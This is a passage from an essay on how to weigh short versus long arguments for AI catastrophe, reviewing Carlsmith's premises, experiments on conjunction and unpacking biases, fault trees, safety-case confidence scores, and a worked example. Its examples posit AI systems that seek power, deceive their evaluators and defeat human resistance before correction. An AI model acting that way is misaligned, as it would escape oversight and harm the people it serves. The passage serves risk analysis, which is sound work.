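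Even 9.9% isn't the figure Carlsmith's reasoning would give for APS systems that arrive in the 2020s, because his 40% for premise 3 covered every arrival date up to 2070. He mentioned that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and an early arrival leaves much less. Soares likewise said that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. But working with real systems might show that power-seeking is easier to remove than Carlsmith feared, which would lower the probability of premise 3.

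In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. Greater confidence in premises 1 and 2 can't fully explain the change, because setting both to 100% would raise his 2021 total only to just below 10%. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or given more weight to catastrophes outside the six premises. In 2023 he wrote that the superforecasters had moved him somewhat in their direction, but not heavily, and he gave no new estimate.

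## What do experiments show about splitting and compressing judgments?

Soares got a lower probability of catastrophe from six premises than from three, and Garfinkel got a lower one from six premises than he would have guessed directly. Since at least the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people split and combine judgments, mostly with questions about bags of marbles, patients and cars that won't start. In many of their experiments, a longer description made an outcome seem more likely. Adding items can raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether the items must all be true or are alternatives, and on whether people judge the whole at once or one part at a time.

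### Adding detail to a forecast

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of several events in the following year. For half the students, one event was a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. For the other half, it was an earthquake in California that caused a flood just as deadly. The second group gave higher estimates, although any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

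The two psychologists ran the same kind of test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

| Judges | Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | A flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
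| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

(The percentages are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

Adding a cause more than tripled the forecasters' estimate for the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The first probability is higher, so relying on it raises their estimate. This is almost the opposite of the first fault Yudkowsky alleges, which is that people who suppose the early steps have happened don't raise their probabilities for the later ones enough. These forecasters seem instead to have partly forgotten that Russia might not invade.

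An added detail misleads more people when it fits the rest of the story. In another test, 115 students read about a Mr F., picked at random in a health survey of men in British Columbia. Of these students, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with an unrelated Mr G. being over 55, the error rate fell to 29% among 90 other people. Carlsmith's premises are linked much as age and heart attacks are, since strong incentives help to explain why someone deploys a dangerous system. A reader who takes in all six as a story and then gives a single probability may therefore find catastrophe more likely than a reader who sees only the conclusion.

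These results show that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is wrong. The students who judged the flood alone may not have thought of earthquakes. In that case their 2.2% was too low, and the longer description reminded the other group of something relevant.

### Judging a series of steps as a whole

Bar-Hillel studied a related error in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), in which people chose between bets. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, an article that Tversky and Kahneman published a year later, describes three of them:

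- drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red, which has a probability of 50%;
- drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time (48%);
- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red (52%).

Most people preferred the bet on seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on one red in seven draws, so they chose the less likely bet both times. The probabilities are so close that the choices show only the direction of the error, and choosing a 48% bet over a 50% one would cost very little.

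Tversky and Kahneman explain the error by *anchoring*, which means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. People start from the 90% chance of a single red and don't come down far enough for seven reds. In one demonstration, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. In another, high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median answer was 2,250, compared with 512 for students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

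On this account, people overestimate the chance that a plan with many parts will succeed, and underestimate the chance that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor will fail. Soares could use this to argue that readers are too hopeful about survival, since he thinks survival requires many things to go right. But the same bias should make readers overestimate the chance of catastrophe if a writer presents it as a series of steps and they judge all the steps at once.

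In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) used a task closer in form to a three-premise argument. He asked people in several ways for the probability that three independent events would all happen. As a group, they greatly overestimated it. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability of the least likely event, and even those who did tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

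Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether they were causally linked. Her results suggest that people use different strategies, so a reader may not be able to apply a standard correction for this mistake.

### Multiplying compared with guessing

If people guess joint probabilities badly, they might do better to judge each step and multiply. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports an experiment that helps to test this, because the researchers knew the right answers. They showed marbles from five coloured boxes to 29 students in Basel. Some marbles were solid and some striped, and the students had to learn the proportions by watching. The students then estimated the chance of drawing each kind from one box, and the chance of getting a particular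 pair of results from two boxes. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a bonus.

Participants overestimated the probability for two boxes together by an average of 17 or 18 percentage points. In about half of cases, they gave the pair a higher probability than one of its parts. More practice improved their ranking of the pairs from likely to unlikely but didn't reduce the overestimation.

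For most of the students, an averaging rule predicted the answers better than multiplication did. The rule gives the less likely draw a weight of 80% and the more likely one 20%. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so someone who follows this rule will always overestimate the probability of the pair if the separate estimates are right.

The separate estimates weren't right, however. The students put the chance of a solid marble at 83% for one box and 82% for another, when it was 95% for both. They also put the chance of a striped marble from those boxes at 24% and 27%, when it was 5%. This is the drift towards the middle of the scale that Yudkowsky complains about. Applying both methods to the students' average estimates gives a rough idea of when multiplying helps:

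| Pair of draws | Correct answer | Multiplying the students' estimates | Averaging rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two solid marbles, each 95% likely | 90% | 68% | 82% |
| Two solid marbles, one 50% and one 80% likely | 40% | 38% | 57% |
| Two striped marbles, each 5% likely | 0.25% | 6% | 25% |

Multiplying is much better in the last two rows but worse in the first, because averaging happens to offset some of the students' caution about each draw. The difference between the two methods' results grows with the number of steps. Six draws at 95% have a joint probability of 74%. A student who puts each one at 83% would get 33% by multiplying and 83% by averaging.

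So whether Carlsmith's readers should trust the product of the premises' probabilities depends partly on the true probabilities. If each premise is almost certain given the earlier ones, as Soares thinks, slightly low estimates for each can make the product far too low. If several premises have a probability nearer 50%, a single guess at the probability that all the premises are true is likely to be less accurate than the product.

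This also suggests another explanation for the gap between Garfinkel's two answers. He suspected that the product was too low, but his direct guess may instead have been too high, as the students' guesses were. We can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues found that people made better estimates, and overestimated less, when they had memory aids for the separate probabilities. Laying out the structure also helped in one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. They offered students bets on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% of those playing for real money bet on the sequence green-red-green-red-red-red rather than on the same sequence without the first green. The longer sequence can't be more probable, because it contains the shorter one. When the experimenters instead showed 88 other students an argument for each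 sequence, 76% picked the correct argument. Spelling out steps can therefore help people reason better, even if the probabilities they give each step are still imperfect.

### Splitting one possibility into several

In a bet on seven reds in a row, every step must succeed. Other experiments split a claim into alternatives, any one of which would make it true. For example, "AI causes a catastrophe" can be expanded to "AI causes a catastrophe through a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a gradual loss of human control or some other means". The two descriptions cover the same futures, so they should get the same probability.

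Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that they often don't. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

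Psychologists call it *unpacking* when someone lists the cases that a description covers. Unpacking can increase the description's support by reminding people of cases they had forgotten or making familiar ones more prominent. Suppose a reader has a support of 20 for catastrophe and 80 for no catastrophe, and so judges catastrophe 20% likely. If a list of routes to catastrophe raises the 20 to 35, the judged probability becomes 35/115, or 30%. If a list of ways to survive instead raises the 80 to 120, it becomes 20/140, or 14%.

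Cappelen and colleagues use a list of the second kind, their four survival stories, to argue that the risk is significant. But support theory predicts that reading these stories, which cover technical limits, bans, alignment and oversight, would make some readers more hopeful.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory by describing a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%. The second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities. The longer list alone lowered the probability given to gastroenteritis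 from 31% to 16%.

In a second test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the rates in published studies, so the estimates were inaccurate as well as inconsistent. With only two possibilities, the total was close to 100%. Among 149 medical students, one group put the man's chance of leaving hospital alive at 78%, and another put his chance of dying there at 21%, for a total of 99%.

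These findings fit the "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which listing routes to an outcome makes the outcome look too likely. But the effect isn't reliable. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical cases of an event didn't change its judged probability, and listing atypical ones lowered it. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease".

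*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) had reported the same pattern with 162 students in Britain and the United States. One question concerned Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, while others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56% with no example, 57% with a likely one such as tarantulas, and 45% with an unlikely one such as horses. The example had to be part of the question to have this effect, since having students memorise a list containing the word "horses" beforehand made no difference.

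The researchers think this happens because people think of a category through a few typical members. An unlikely example replaces the ones they would have thought of, so the whole category seems less probable. Linch, for example, describes an AI that cools the planet to make its data centres more efficient. This may make catastrophe seem more likely to readers who find it plausible, but those who find it far-fetched may think catastrophe less likely than if Linch had given no example.

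The variety of the examples also matters. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, ran four experiments with 1,115 participants. People gave a higher probability that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". In the first experiment, the probabilities people gave when the question had no examples fell between the two. A writer who lists three kinds of cyberattack might therefore make catastrophe seem less likely than one who lists a cyberattack, a disease and a slow loss of control, even if both add "or in some other way".

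### Causes missing from the list

A short argument leaves things out, so it matters whether people allow for what they can't see. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Some participants were experienced mechanics. One group saw a diagram with seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and, last, "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with three branches missing.

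The mechanics in the second group should have assigned all the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems". Suppose that people given the full diagram put eight cars there and 40 in the branches missing from the shorter one. People given the shorter diagram should then put 48 cars under "all other problems". If they put only 20 there, they have wrongly blamed the other 28 on the causes they can see. *Fault Trees* reports that people made this kind of error and were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Splitting one branch into two also made it seem more important, although adding detail to the diagram as a whole had only small effects.

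Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the error. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a fault belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Each of these could also affect someone who accepts the first three of Linch's four steps. That reader may not think of recalls and off switches, may assume that "end very badly" already allows for them, or may trust Linch to have mentioned anything that could prevent the outcome.

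This is the best experimental support for the view that short arguments hide their premises, but long arguments can leave things out too. Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his six premises. People tend to set this kind of "all other problems" estimate too low, though Carlsmith had at least considered which catastrophes might belong there, which the mechanics had no particular prompt to do.

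### What carries over to arguments about AI

The experiments count against the claim that a long list always lowers estimates. People who judge a detailed forecast as a whole often overestimate its probability, and a list of alternatives can push an estimate in either direction. Yudkowsky's narrower claim is about people who put a number on each step and multiply, which few of these participants did. The marble experiment suggests that he is right about nearly certain steps, and that multiplying works well for less certain steps.

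Professional forecasters and doctors made these errors, as students did, so we can reasonably expect some of them from people who read about AI. But the size of an effect measured with marbles is a poor guide to its size in a dispute over alignment. The draws were independent and had known probabilities. Most of the tasks had two or three parts, and Bar-Hillel's seven draws were all alike. Participants usually judged a sentence or two without reading any reasons to believe it. Nobody in Basel disputed what was in the boxes, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers gave his third premise probabilities ranging from 0.1% to 95%.

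A direct test would randomly assign people to read different versions of one argument about AI. Carlsmith's six-premise and three-premise versions would work well because they share a conclusion and a deadline. The two texts should contain the same evidence and be about equally long, so that the experiment can separate the effect of the number of premises from the effect of reading more. A third group could read the three-premise version with a list of the claims it leaves unstated.

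Each reader would give a probability for every premise and for the conclusion. Half would judge the conclusion first, so that they couldn't copy it from the product, and the researchers would do the multiplying. If six premises gave a lower product than three, but both groups judged the conclusion equally likely, the split would have changed the arithmetic but not readers' beliefs. If the readers of six premises also judged the conclusion less likely, the extra steps would have affected what they believed, perhaps by reminding them of ways catastrophe could fail to happen.

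The test still couldn't show which group was closer to the truth about AI. For that, the researchers would need to repeat it on events whose outcomes people can check within a year or two, such as elections or product launches.

It would also need many more people than the twelve whose reviews Open Philanthropy published. Suppose individual estimates typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, which is plausible given how far apart the reviewers were. Researchers would then need about 170 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between two versions at the usual 5% significance level.

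## How should a reader discount a short and a long version of the same case?

If two versions of a case make the same claims, they deserve the same credence, because rewording an argument doesn't change what will happen. If a reader gets 19% from the short version and 14% from the long one, at least one answer must be off by 2.5 percentage points or more, but the gap doesn't show which one.

Mistakes like this are normal. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student gave coherent answers, meaning answers that obey the rules of probability. The researchers then calculated the coherent probabilities closest to each student's answers. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) also deals with repairing inconsistent estimates.

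This kind of repair would replace 19% and 14% with a number in between. But if the reader got 19% only because she forgot that people can switch machines off, the compromise would keep part of her mistake, and she would do better to find it.

A reader should first check that the two versions make the same claims. *The Basic Case For Doom* concludes that there is a non-trivial chance of AI killing everyone in the next few decades, but its 50% estimate for superintelligent AI covers only the next decade. Someone who gives superintelligence 80% over the longer period and keeps the other three figures gets 10% instead of 6%, even though the number of premises is the same.

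### Discounting a short version

The reader first gives each stated premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. She then treats the step from the premises to the conclusion as another premise, and estimates how likely the conclusion is if all the stated premises are true.

Engineers do something similar in a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system, such as a railway or an aircraft, is safe enough to use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say each step can have a "sideclaim", which states the conditions under which the premises support the conclusion. They say these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. In one of their examples, an engineer has 90% confidence that the known hazards are gone and 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Confidence that the system is safe is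 then 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%.

Finally, the reader splits the step whose probability estimate she trusts least. This isn't always the step with the lowest probability, since she may have good reasons for a 50% estimate and have only guessed an 80% one.

### Discounting a long version

The reader of a long list first deletes any step that the others already imply and adjusts the remaining probabilities where necessary. She then estimates each step again, assuming the earlier ones came true. It helps to write the earlier steps as news, such as "companies have deployed these systems, and their goals are wrong", before asking what happens next.

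She also has to add the routes that the list leaves out. If C is the catastrophe and A means that all the premises are true, then:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

If the argument is valid, P(C | A) is 1. The last factor, the chance of catastrophe when some premise is false, is usually small, but it can still matter because it is multiplied by the probability that some premise is false, which is large. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe, which implies that this factor is about 1% to 2%. That fits his remark that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false.

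Other people would give a much higher figure. One reader of *The Basic Case For Doom* put the chance of superintelligence in the next decade below 10%, and doubted that AI would pursue long-term goals of its own. But he thought people could do terrible harm with AI, and suggested treating it as ten times as risky as nuclear weapons. For him, most of the risk lies outside the four premises, so multiplying their probabilities would leave most of it out. He should add that risk only if the conclusion covers misuse.

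### A worked example

Nora reads a short argument much like Linch's. She counts it as a catastrophe if AI kills most people or permanently takes control from them, whoever started it. Her figures, each assuming the earlier steps, are:

1. Companies build AI that outdoes people at almost every important task: 0.8.
2. Many of these systems pursue goals in the real world: 0.8.
3. Some of them have badly wrong goals, and developers deploy them anyway: 0.5.
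4. This leads to catastrophe: 0.6.

The product is 19%. The fourth step is her price for the move from the premises to the conclusion. It is also the figure she trusts least, so she splits it into three:

- **4a.** The systems seek power on a large scale: 0.8.
- **4b.** They defeat human resistance before anyone corrects them: 0.6.
- **4c.** The result is permanent and very bad: 0.9.

These multiply to 0.43, which lowers the total to 14%. That leaves an 86% chance that at least one step is false. To find the chance of catastrophe in those cases, she considers each step that could be the first to fail.

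| First step to fail | Chance of this | Chance of catastrophe anyway | Added risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Very capable AI | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2. Goals in the real world | 16% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 3. Badly wrong goals | 32% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 4a. Power-seeking | 6% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 4b. Defeat of human resistance | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 4c. Permanent and very bad result | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Any of these | 86% | 3% on average | 2.6% |

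In the second and third rows, for example, she is thinking of terrorists who use an obedient AI to design a disease. Adding 2.6% to the 14% gives about 16%. If she had put the average at 10% instead of 3%, the total would have been 22%, so the average deserves as much thought as any of the steps.

### Was 0.6 or 0.43 the better price?

Nora has given two different probabilities for the same step. To compare them, she can imagine 100 futures in which steps 1 to 3 all come true. On her split figures, the systems don't seek much power in 20 of these futures. They seek it and lose in 32, and they win in another 5 but the result is temporary or not so bad. That makes 57 futures without a catastrophe, while her original 0.6 implied only 40.

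She should now ask which of the 57 she had in mind when she said 0.6. If she hadn't thought about people fighting back, then 0.6 was a mistake and 0.43 is better. If she had thought about all three kinds of escape and still said 0.6, she has to find the missing 17 catastrophes in one of these places:

- **One step is too low.** Only 4b could explain the whole difference, and it would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.83. Even certainty about 4a or 4c wouldn't be enough.
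- **All three steps are a little too low.** Figures of 0.88, 0.72 and 0.95 multiply to 0.6.
- **The split leaves out a route.** About 30% of the 57 escapes would have to end in catastrophe some other way. Nora's table gives those cases 6% at most, so she can't say this without changing the table. If she does keep 0.6 for this reason, she mustn't add the same routes again at the end.

The second explanation is the hardest to rule out, because it only requires the estimate for each step to be 5 to 12 percentage points too low. But timidity distorts estimates most when a step is nearly certain, as in the marble experiment, and most of Nora's doubt is about 4b. So 0.43 is the better estimate unless she has a reason to think that AI would beat people five times out of six.

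She should also check that she learned something from the list of escapes, since listing them separately can by itself make escape seem more likely. If she can't name a fact or argument she had overlooked, she has less reason to abandon 0.6.

If she still can't decide, she can average the two estimates and use 0.52. Averaging is safe here because, unlike in the two-outlook example, only one step is in dispute. With other routes added, the total is then about 19%, and even if she keeps 0.6, it is only 22%.

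### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same formula for a different purpose. In that paper, A means that the argument is sound, so "not A" covers errors in the reasoning and the arithmetic as well as false premises. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if the report is flawed, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

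*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post, describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 99.9999999% chance of winning. Most of the chance that the incumbent loses comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

This correction barely affects Nora's estimate. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her reasoning is badly flawed, and puts the risk at 10% in that case, her estimate stays at about 16%. The correction changes Thorstad's estimate much more, because his credences in Carlsmith's premises multiplied to 0.00002%. A 1% chance of a serious flaw, with a 1% risk of catastrophe if there is one, would raise that to about 0.01%, or 500 times as much. Ord and colleagues point out that the correction also lowers very high estimates. A pessimist who puts the risk at 99%, but allows a 10% chance of being badly wrong and a 20% risk in that case, would come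 down to 91%.

Flaws are common enough to take seriously. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results.

### When to stop splitting

Steps can always be split further, so a reader should stop when the parts are no easier to judge than the whole, or when she has no evidence that bears on them separately.

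Ord and colleagues usefully divide the soundness of a scientific argument into three questions: whether its background theory is good enough, whether its model fits the problem, and whether the calculations are right. Different evidence bears on each, so they can make estimates that they could not get by asking only whether the argument is sound. For calculations, they use hospital records, in which about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose, and guess that a careful person makes a mistake in about one simple calculation in a thousand.

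Nora might split 4b in a similar way. The systems win if nobody notices the danger in time, or if people notice but can't stop them. Tests of how often AI systems deceive their evaluators are relevant to the first possibility, and knowledge of how quickly operators can shut a system down is relevant to the second. Suppose she gives the first a 30% chance, and gives people who do notice a 43% chance of failing. The total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43, or about 60%, the same as before. The split doesn't lower her estimate because these are alternatives, not steps that must all happen.

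Splitting 4b into beating the police, then the army, then other countries would be much less useful. She has no separate evidence about any of these, so she would replace one guess with three, and her timidity could lower the answer each time. Splitting 4c isn't worthwhile either, because even if she became certain that 4c is true, her 14% would rise only to 15%.

Carlsmith used a looser version of this rule. He thought his six premises represented his main uncertainties, in "chunks" that felt roughly right to him. He would have liked more precise premises, which make it easier for people to disagree, but warned that too much precision can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios", leaving the premises to cover fewer of them.

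### Who chose the number of steps?

A way of dividing the argument into premises that suits one person may not suit another. Carlsmith made strong incentives a separate premise because he had real doubts about them. A reader who is sure of the incentives but unsure whether regulators would act in time could merge his first two premises and split his fifth.

The author's purpose also suggests where to look for mistakes. Someone who wants to persuade newcomers has a reason to keep the list short, so a reader should look for a step that combines several, like Nora's fourth. A sceptic has a reason to make the list long, as Yudkowsky noted, so the reader should look for steps that are nearly certain but have been given middling probabilities. Neither motive makes the argument wrong, and an honest author can also choose a bad list by accident.

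Most of the people Carlsmith discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it, and he expected this to bias him in ways that were hard to correct. But the whole story also felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are usually wrong. He tried to allow for both in his probability estimates, but only hazily. A reader who then lowers his overall estimate because the story sounds too specific may be applying the same discount twice.

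### How much does the conclusion claim?

The gap between two estimates matters only if it changes what the reader should believe or do. Nora's estimates of 14% and 19% are both too low to make catastrophe likely, but high enough to support taking some precaution.

How much precaution is justified depends on its drawbacks. Suppose a measure would cut the risk by a tenth, and its drawbacks are a thousandth as bad as the catastrophe. It is worth taking if the risk is above 1%. Nora's estimates of 14% and 19% are both above that, so she doesn't need to know which is better. If the drawbacks are fifteen times as bad, the risk has to be above 15%, and the decision depends on which estimate she uses.

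The "rapid and dramatic change" argument, from *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, has a very weak conclusion. In paraphrase:

1. AI is likely to change every part of life, and to do so faster than anything has since our species began.
2. Such change is hard to steer precisely, especially when the technology is new and many powerful groups want different things.
3. So it is possible that the change will go badly against human flourishing.

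The argument has no premises about goals, power-seeking or a fight between people and machines, so doubts about those can't refute it. Its first premise is bold, but the conclusion could easily be true without it, since slower change can also go badly. This robustness comes with a weak conclusion, since even a one-in-a-million risk makes extinction "possible". The author accepts that the argument implies nothing about how likely extinction is, but he thinks it should be enough anyway and finds talk about exact probabilities distracting.

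Whether a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough depends on what people want to do about it. He suggests that governments and AI companies should be able to respond sanely to surprises, that people should understand the technology as deeply as possible, and that peace and the rule of law would help. Most of these are worth having even if AI turns out to be harmless, so a bare possibility is nearly enough to justify them. Justifying a worldwide ban on AI research would take a further premise, that the risk is large enough to outweigh what people would lose, and supporting that premise brings back most of the steps that the short argument avoided.

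*The Basic Case For Doom* defends precaution with an analogy. If you let your five-year-old drive you on the freeway, you aren't certain to die, but you still shouldn't do it. The analogy shows that a risk can deserve action without being certain. But an adult driver would get you there just as well, so you lose nothing by refusing the child, whereas people who give up advanced AI also give up its benefits.

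### Confidence scores in safety cases

Engineers have tried to formalize this sort of discounting. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves. They found that nine could give implausible results. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to build on.

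Three of the techniques gave very different scores depending on how the engineers had divided the hazards. In one example, there was good evidence that the engineers had eliminated 19 hazards, but very poor evidence that they had eliminated a twentieth. The technique scored the support for the overall safety claim at 0.765, which counted as acceptable. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled the 19 hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079, which was unacceptable.

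Bloomfield and Rushby use a simple average to show how splitting a claim can raise a case's score. If an engineer has 95% confidence in one claim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%, because ten of the eleven claims now have high confidence. Multiplying has the opposite effect for a timid reader, whose score falls as steps are added.

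They call this example contrived and say that confidence should change when the claims do. For instance, a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign. That is right about tests, but confidence in each part would have to fall to about 75% to keep the average at 72.5%, and nothing guarantees that it will. It is safer to divide the original claim's weight among its parts. If each of the ten small claims counts for 5% of the total and the doubtful one still counts for 50%, the average stays at 72.5% with no change in confidence. Nora has to make a similar adjustment when she splits a step.

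Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in each claim, but no longer recommend this for general use. In a large safety case, the product was always very low and hardly depended on how the argument worked. They still multiply where that suits the reasoning. But claims in a safety case often support the same conclusion in different ways, as testing a program and analysing its code do, and then a second claim should raise confidence rather than lower it. They also calculate scores only after reviewers judge the argument sound, so one very doubtful claim stops the process. Readers of arguments about AI can't follow that rule, because those arguments quite normally include premises with a probability of 50%.

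Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has shown that the scores are trustworthy or found reliable figures to put into them, and that people can trust a precise number more than they should. They don't dispute the probability theory behind the techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that people can put too much trust in precise numbers. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, managers relied on risk calculations even though engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Words can also mislead, as when people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways.

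Graydon and Holloway suggest a test that would also work for Nora's method. Different engineers will write different safety arguments for the same system, and a good technique should give all the acceptable ones similar scores. Nora could ask a friend with the same evidence to split the case in his own way. If he gets 12% or 20%, she can be fairly comfortable with her 16%, but if he gets 2%, they should compare their steps before either relies on a number.
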